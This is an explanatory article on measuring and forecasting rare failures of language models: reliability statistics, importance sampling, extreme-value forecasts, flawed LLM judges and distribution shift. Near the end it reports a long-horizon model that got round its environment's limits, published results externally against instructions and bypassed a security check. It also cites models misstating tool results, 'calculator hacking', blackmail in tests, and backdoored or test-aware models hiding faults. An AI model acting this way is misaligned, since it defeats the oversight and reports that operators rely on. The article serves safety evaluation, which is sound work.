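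Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem either, because common faults tend to show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one set of test data from Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester would restart the count of failure-free trials after every change, including each time a developer retrains an AI model.

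Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. With 10,000 copies, three million one-hour tasks would take less than two weeks. But the developer would need three million tasks that are different enough to count as separate trials, and a reliable way to mark the results. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their argument and observe that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, which shifts the doubt to the test equipment and the "oracle" that decides whether each output is right. If an automatic judge detects only half of a model's failures, the upper bound that the rule of three gives for the failure rate after n trials with no detected failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

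### Adding other evidence

These arguments are about testing alone. A developer can make a stronger claim by adding other evidence, but each kind requires a further assumption. (Methods that extrapolate from milder failures to rarer ones also need assumptions, about the shape of the tail.)

Bayesian statistics can combine the test results with what people already know about similar systems, which is represented by a prior distribution. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is better to be "candid than conservative", because cautious upper bounds can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose an old safeguard fails 0.5% of the time, and a new one has passed all 300 of its trials. The upper bound on the new one's failure rate is 1%, so an operator who compares this bound with the old rate will keep the old safeguard, although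 the new one is probably better.

Confidence in extreme reliability has to come almost entirely from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe before testing that the system will run that long without failing. Such a belief usually rests on the reliability of the developer's earlier products, which assumes that the new one is similar. Even then, if a method has produced five reliable products out of five, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the sixth only an 86% chance of being reliable. Similarity is also a risky assumption for AI models, since a small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions.

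Another option is to use harder tests. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that this model is unsafe fall ninefold. With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to get equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. But if the attack also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed attack cuts the odds by only a third. To estimate these percentages, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault, and they must assume that the new model would respond to the attack in a similar way. That assumption is wrong if the new model recognises the test and hides the fault, or if its fault has a trigger that the attack doesn't include, like the backdoors planted in *Sleeper Agents*.

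Engineers in other fields can often infer from a hard test that something is safe in ordinary use, because they know which conditions put more stress on it. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will normally hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such scale of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than above some level of load. A model that resists an elaborate attack may therefore still fail on a plain request.

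Knowledge of how a system works can support much stronger claims. In their later paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating proofs and careful design as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a system has no faults. If an engineer is 99% sure that a component is perfect, and is confident that it would fail at most once in 1,000 uses if it is not perfect, the overall chance of failure per use is at most one in 100,000. This assumes that the proof correctly describes the real system and its surroundings.

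Nobody can yet give such a proof for a whole language model, but one is feasible for simple software around the model. Huang describes a gate that blocks any attempt to restore a telephone line once a record has shown that the line's contract has ended. The gate rejected all 30 forbidden calls when Huang replayed them. It will stop every such call, however often the agent tries, provided all calls go through the gate and it keeps the relevant records.

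Designers can also avoid needing extreme reliability from complex software. The 1993 paper cites guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant had to be safer than that, it needed separate protection.

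## Measuring and forecasting rare failures

A test that records only whether a model failed does not show how likely failure was. A model may refuse two harmful requests in a test, even though it would comply with one of them once in 100 attempts and with the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability shows how likely failure is even if the model never fails in the test, and testers can use it to estimate the risk over many more uses.

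For a batch of n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Worst-query risk, the highest probability that any single query produces the failure, can be very different from aggregate risk, the probability that at least one query does. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the failure, the worst-query risk is one in a million but the aggregate risk is about 63%. Aggregate risk matters more for ordinary use, while worst-query risk is the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, since the attacker can keep repeating the most effective query.

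### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The simplest way to measure an elicitation probability is to ask the same question many times and count the failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* with the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without any trick wording. They took one answer per request from each of five open models by always choosing the highest-scoring token, then drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful.

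| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These models are small by late-2026 standards, but all of them had gone through safety training. A request counts toward the last column if even one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so the figure for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't mean that it complies with 74% of harmful requests. Someone who asks once will nearly always get a refusal, but someone who runs a script to repeat the request overnight may get a harmful answer.

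One answer per request is also a poor way to compare models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same score on one attempt but ended up ten percentage points apart after repeated attempts. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) used about 90 prompts from another safety benchmark and found that models that scored alike on three answers per prompt at temperature zero had substantially different failure rates under heavier sampling. Broadwater warns that repeated answers from a hosted model may not be fully independent.

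### Importance sampling

Direct sampling requires many answers when failures are rare. Estimating the failure rate with a typical error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures, or about 100 million answers if the model fails once in a million.

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a version of the model that researchers have made likelier to fail, and then correcting for the change. If p(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, q(x) is the modified version's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from k answers is

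(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer one time in a million and the modified version gives it one time in ten. Among 1,000 answers from the modified version, about 100 will be harmful. Each gets a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001, so the weights add up to about 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 gives the original model's rate of one in a million, with a typical error of about 10%.

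The estimate is correct on average if the modified version can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but a single estimate may still be badly wrong. Suppose the original also gives a second harmful answer nine times in a million, which brings its true failure rate to ten in a million, but the modified version gives that answer only once in a million. In about 999 of every 1,000 experiments of this size, the second answer never comes up, and the estimate stays near one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining experiment, it comes up with a weight of 9, and the estimate is about 900 times the true rate.

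Long answers make this worse, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios between the two versions' probabilities for each token. If that ratio is 1.05 at each of 500 tokens, the weight is about 40 billion.

Angell and colleagues searched for a modified version that keeps the weights stable. With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The reduction was similar when they measured sycophancy and hallucination on small sets of leading questions. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

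The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples had found no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about failures much rarer than one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far smaller. For example, Phi-4's estimated probability of answering one particular request harmfully is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to confirm by direct sampling.

### Other estimators

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, so no modified version is needed. A program generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones, using the model's internal state as a sign of where each is heading. It copies answers from small groups that seem to be heading towards failure and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the answers'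 weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, if 10 of 1,000 equally weighted answers seem to be heading towards failure, their combined weight is 0.01. Expanding them to 500 copies gives each copy a weight of 0.00002, so if five copies fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.0001.

The estimate is correct on average however the program groups the answers, but the efficiency gain was modest. On a tiny story-writing model with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the best settings were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The average of 40 runs was within 5% of the reference value, though the spread between runs was larger than the failure rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of harmful request with 1,024 samples per run. The average of five runs differed from the reference value by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues'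 method. But two of the three failure rates were above 2%, where 1,024 direct samples would give a typical error below 20%.

A clearer advantage is that the samples stay useful when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues widened their definition until the event was between six and seven times as common, then re-estimated its rate from the old samples. Their method's estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Importance sampling's estimate was 58% too low because its modified version had concentrated on the original kind of failure.

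Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead put more effort into making a good modified version of the model. They tested their importance sampling on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting that was easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the work of preparing the modified version. They say the sampling needed to check hundreds of estimates limited the size of the models they could study.

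Yang and colleagues also tested a method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). The method repeatedly rewrites the end of a text and tends to keep changes that make it more unusual. Dorman and colleagues had used it to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

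Another approach is to measure failures where they are common and extrapolate to where they are rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to write code that compares two secret tokens safely. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs usually produce no failure, and it took a few hundred thousand to show by direct sampling that the training had made failures rarer. The paper's method collects failures from a single version of the model modified to fail more often, and uses their token probabilities to estimate how fast the failure rate falls as that version is changed back into the real model. With about 1,000 labelled answers, it can estimate rates down to about one in 100,000.

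*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes an earlier form of this extrapolation, tested on Qwen 3 4B. A reader pointed out a weakness that the method shares with importance sampling. If a model can call someone a "numbskull" or a "buffoon", and the modified version uses only "numbskull" more often, the extrapolation will miss every "buffoon". Reichherzer and colleagues found a similar problem when they moved from short expressions to whole functions, where failures took several forms that the modified version didn't always reproduce.

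All these methods hold the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the answer, but a model can also fail because of a rare input. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) deals with benchmarks that models answer almost perfectly, where the target may be 99.999% accuracy. Its method learns which questions a model is likely to get wrong, samples them more often, and corrects the estimated failure rate for the oversampling.

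For open-ended text there may be too many possible inputs to search. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore argues for methods that can estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, try this with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps:

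P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level)

If a rare event is split into nine steps, each with a 10% chance given the one before, its probability is one in a billion, and a program can estimate each step's probability from a small sample. Parulekar and Liu define the steps by how close the model comes to choosing a particular token. Their program explores possible internal states of the network rather than texts, so it never has to find a failing input. But it needs an approximate description of which internal states are common, and errors in that description carry over to the result.

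| Method | Models in the tests | Rarest failures checked | Samples per estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | five open chat models | about 1 in 10,000 | 500 to 1,000 | generally agrees with 10,000 direct samples |
| Weighted ensembles (Liu and colleagues) | a 33-million-parameter story model, two chat models | about 1 in 100,000 | 14,336 (story model) or 1,024 (chat models) | 40-run average within 5% at best, wide spread between runs |
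| Importance sampling (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 | 1 in a billion | 128, after preparing the modified version | on average, 95% of runs within a factor of 16 (GPT-2, events below 1 in 10 million) |
| Extrapolation (Reichherzer and colleagues) | versions of Qwen3-8B | about 1 in 100,000 | up to about 1,000 labelled, plus an unlabelled scan | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of 3 |
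| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | networks of 1, 2 and 4 layers | 1 in a billion | no full answers needed | little overall bias, wide scatter |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the rarest events involve the smallest models and the simplest definitions of failure. No method in the table has been shown to measure a one-in-a-billion rate of harmful conduct in a frontier model.

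### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

It is also hard to say which of two estimates is better. If the true rate is one in a million, estimates of zero and two in a million are equally far off, but an estimate of zero could lead a developer to ignore a real danger. Comparing logarithms treats a tenfold error the same way whatever the true rate, but it gives an estimate of zero an infinite error, and some estimators often return zero.

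Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets how heavily the rule penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, a tenfold underestimate receives the same penalty as a tenfold overestimate. If α is 2, the penalty for the underestimate is nearly five times as large. The rule is "proper", meaning that an estimator gets the lowest penalty on average by reporting its actual estimate.

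Which method performed better depended on α, which sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. When both were penalized about equally, multilevel splitting beat the best older method on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly tied with it on the 2-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer it for that reason. The reference values are uncertain because they come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times.

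### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

Knowing the elicitation probability for one query accurately does little to help predict it for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. To forecast failures in use, a developer needs to know how elicitation probabilities vary across queries, including those too rare to appear in the test.

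Jones and colleagues' method takes the most dangerous queries in a test and extends the pattern they form. It has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier query.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
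4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds.

For the last step, set S to 1/n and call the unknown score Q. The line then gives −log n = aQ + b, so

Q = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print Q as −(log n − b)/a, but the sign in front of b is wrong and doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct form, −(log n + b)/a. The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q)).

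Suppose that in a test the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. For simplicity, take the line through these two points instead of ten. Its slope a is −5.68 and b is −19.52. Each time the share of queries gets ten times smaller, −log p shrinks by a third:

| Riskiest share of queries | −log p at the threshold | Elicitation probability at the threshold |
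|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.82 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 0.1% | 9.21 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 0.01% | 6.14 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 0.001% | 4.09 | 0.017 (forecast) |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for the top 0.01% would be 99%.

The forecast also implies that a batch of 100,000 queries should contain about one with a failure probability above 0.017, nine more above 0.002, and 90 more above 0.0001. Even if each of these probabilities is at the bottom of its range, the chance of at least one failure in the batch is about 4.5%, although no query in the test failed as often as once in 1,000.

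The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that forms a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores are of the Gumbel type. They support this by analogy with how regularly a model's loss falls during training, but they don't prove it.

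Their main test covered dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each one, the researchers used a version of Claude without safety training to generate 100,000 queries. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. To save money, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence.

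Jones and colleagues' forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumed that all the scores followed a bell curve, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. For the average error to reach 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally very wrong. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

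The method did better on larger probabilities. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions for roles such as sales or medical assistant, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. But a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

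Angell and colleagues also used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the risk in the unseen 70%, and the forecasts were close. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both parts.

### When the line bends

The forecast depends on the tail staying smooth beyond the test data. Schwarzer and Niekum give an example in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably include none of these, while ten billion uses will include about 100. If results on the other prompts show no sign of the failure, a forecast extrapolated from them will miss it.

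Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three main parts. The first is noise. The ten highest scores depend partly on luck, and with the usual way of fitting the line, this tends to make the forecast too high. The second is curvature in the tail, which can push the forecast either way. The third is a rare kind of input that is missing from the test, which makes the forecast too low.

They then tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues' forecasts had more often been too high. Jones and colleagues got all their queries about each substance by giving the same model the same instruction, so those queries may have been much more alike than real users' prompts.

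More data on common inputs may not help, as in Young's example of two regions. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that represents real use. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far its predictions are from the highest scores in the larger set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce that error. This could make the model more predictable by making it more dangerous, so they let each input affect the weights only in a direction that lowers that input's own risk.

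In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, the new training cut the squared forecast error on new inputs about 60-fold, so the typical error fell about eightfold. Training only to reduce risk and correcting the forecast afterwards each cut the squared error less than sixfold. The new training also reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it cut the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training to do the task better cut it by about as much.

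Results on the toxic prompts were weaker. The median improvement in squared error across 40 sets of prompts was 3.3-fold. In one example, which Schwarzer and Niekum chose because its original error was large, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low before training and within 0.3 orders of magnitude afterwards.

This idea is promising because a developer could accept a somewhat riskier model if its worst failures were easier to foresee. But the training data must include the rare kinds of input, because even if the method smooths the tail across everything the developer has collected, it gives no assurance about requests of a kind nobody thought of.

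Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. This is a good reason to prefer extrapolation when testing an agent with access to real systems.

In both forecasting studies, the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. Real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and attackers deliberately adapt. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, where a rising worst-query risk could warn a developer before the first failure.

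### Judges that err more often than the model

A test also needs a way to recognise failures, and for most kinds of harm this is another language model acting as a judge. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge catches a share s of real failures and it wrongly flags a share f of acceptable answers, then

measured rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that these errors make low rates look too high and high rates look too low. For rare failures the false alarms dominate. Here is the effect for a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags only one acceptable answer in 1,000:

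| True failure rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged answers that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% |
| 0.0001% | 0.10% | 99.9% |

The second row matches an example in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). Below that, the measured rate would barely change even if a developer made the model 100 times safer, from one failure in 10,000 to one in a million.

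If s and f are known, the formula can be solved for the true failure rate, θ = (measured rate − f)/(s − f). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and describes how to estimate s and f from answers that people have also labelled. But measuring a failure rate of one in a million requires knowing f to within less than one in a million. By the rule of three, showing that f is below one in a million would take about three million answers that people have checked and found acceptable, with no false alarms among them.

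People have much less work to do if they review only the answers that the judge flags, which would be about 1,000 in a million for the judge in the table. This review removes false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the judge misses, which can be most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of agents that carry out transactions, and found that it caught only about 18% to 22% of the kinds of defect that were present. With a judge like that, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. On one dataset the judge reported no defects. According to the paper, such a result puts no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the answers independently.

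Judge error also affects the results from asking 10,000 times. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 safe answers, which is close to the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. The judge probably did better than this, because it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests put to Olmo-3-7B. Even if all of those flags were mistakes, the false-alarm rate would be about two in 100,000, assuming it was the same for every request. If the judge was equally reliable on the other models, false alarms can explain at most about 18 percentage points of their results. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a possible source of error.

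Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, rightly or wrongly. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing failures that a simple program can recognise. Reichherzer and colleagues use a program that searches the code for an unsafe comparison, and many of Yang and colleagues' rarest events are the appearance of a certain token. Such checks are very reliable but narrow. Jones and colleagues check for a target sentence, so they don't count an answer that gives the same dangerous information in different words.

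## When use differs from testing

A developer could test a model on millions of prompts, grade every answer correctly, and still misestimate how often the model will fail in public use, because the public uses it differently. Statisticians call this difference a distribution shift. Familiar inputs may come up in different proportions, users may enter kinds of input that nobody tested, and tasks may run longer than any test did. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

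### Familiar inputs in new proportions

Suppose a model fails once in a million ordinary cases and once in 100 unusual ones. If u is the share of cases that are unusual, its overall failure rate is

(1 − u) × 0.000001 + u × 0.01

| Unusual cases | Failure rate | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 2 in a million | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 11 in a million | 11,000 |
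| 1% | 101 in a million | 101,000 |

When unusual cases rise from 0.01% to 1% of use, the failure rate rises about fiftyfold, although nobody has changed the model.

Testers who know the failure rate for each type of case can correct for this by putting the new share into the formula. Testing unusual cases separately helps. About 10,000 of them are enough to measure a failure rate of one in 100 with a typical error of 10%, whereas a random sample of the original mix would need 100 million cases to include that many. But testers must know which features make a case risky, and somebody has to notice when such cases become more common.

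A model's rate of misbehaviour can change during use even when the model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT week by week. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in users' requests may not explain all of the variation.

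### Replaying real conversations

Deployment Simulation, a method developed by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, tests a new model on what people recently asked the old one. A program takes a random sample of real conversations, cuts each off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next answer. A judge model checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of answers that show each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same judge on real traffic to check the forecast.

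OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. OpenAI adds that errors in the tail "can be roughly 10x larger". These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers:

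| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast in the top row is impressive, because the rate had tripled since the previous model. The one in the bottom row was 21 times too low and also wrong about the direction of change. (In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.)

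OpenAI registered its forecasts publicly, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. It filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before the release. Williams and colleagues later corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against, and both corrections made their method look worse.

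A forecaster could also assume that each rate will stay where it was with the previous model. Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no more accurate on average. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for 8. This is useful because large changes matter most, but a developer can't know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

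Deployment Simulation was clearly better at predicting the direction of large changes than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Across 13 large changes in banned content, such as hate or extremism, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times. The usual tests did so 7 times, about as often as random guessing would.

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. This splits the error in two:

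forecast / actual rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new ones) × (replay on new ones / actual rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of changed prompts, and the second measures how far the simulation differs from the real service. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the simulation's sampling software and ChatGPT's, and it has since fixed this difference.

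This suggests that prompts change fairly little from one chat model to the next. But the models were similar, and Williams and colleagues warn that the results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. They also left out business accounts, coding tools and conversations with attached files.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. Extreme value forecasts are meant to estimate such rates by extrapolation, but they also depend on later queries resembling the ones in the test.

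### Older, public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private traffic, so the company tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People had agreed to share them in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because the prompts are two or three years out of date, the experiment also measures how much distribution shift worsens the forecasts.

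*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that predictions for ordinary chat were only moderately worse when they were based on WildChat, a public dataset, instead of recent private data. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat prompts even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although this behaviour didn't exist when people wrote the prompts.

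The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours related to tool use, such as lying about tool results or claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. Since 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11, a few very large misses must account for much of this difference. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work.

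Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 11 models from several companies, and their ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, a tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. They aren't sure why. Both methods may detect a general tendency to behave well. Common faults, such as weak handling of uncertainty, may also dominate Petri's overall scores, in which case a good overall score would be little evidence about rare, serious misconduct.

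### Inputs unlike any in training

Past conversations don't include requests that nobody has made yet. If testers have no examples of a new kind of input, they have no failure rate for it, so they can't account for it by reweighting their existing results. With no trials, the only safe upper limit on that rate is 100%.

A well-known early experiment showed how a model can behave well on every familiar input and still have learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a small AI agent to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

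During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward, so more tests on levels like those would not have revealed the difference. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal doesn't. It can be worse than ordinary confusion, because an agent that stays competent can get much further towards the wrong result than one that falls into the first pit.

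The experiment used a tiny agent in a simple game, so it doesn't show how often this happens in large language models. But developers now face a similar problem when they train a model mostly in chats and then use it as an agent, as Anthropic did before its models resorted to blackmail in tests.

### Longer tasks

Task length can create a distribution shift even if every request looks familiar, most simply because a longer task gives a model more chances to fail. A tester could use short tests to work out this extra risk if the risk per hour stays the same.

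OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a model will behave in use as it did in testing. It describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed, and the company paused access.

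Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent about an hour finding a way round the limits on its environment, then published its results outside the company despite instructions to post them only internally. A half-hour test would have ended before the failure. In another case an automatic security check blocked the model, and it worked around the check while openly saying so.

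OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as tasks went on, and that training them to remember helped them stay aligned for longer. A short test can't reveal this kind of decline. A failure can also be hard to recognise from any one action, because each step may look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

OpenAI turned these failures into new evaluations, retrained the model, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of safeguards in the first several weeks.

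OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases before or after the changes. The replays are decent evidence that the company reduced the failures it had already seen, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. OpenAI acknowledges that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

Deployment Simulation could not easily have given warning. Earlier models seldom persisted long enough to get into such situations, so records of their work would contain few examples. Replaying an agent's work is also difficult because its tools depend on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an untested model act on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

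Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. When that model had no extra help, a judge chose its imitation over a real record only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the model had the original record, the right version of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some services. If the judge were guessing, the expected rate would be 50%. OpenAI later ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and it received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

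### Models that recognise a test

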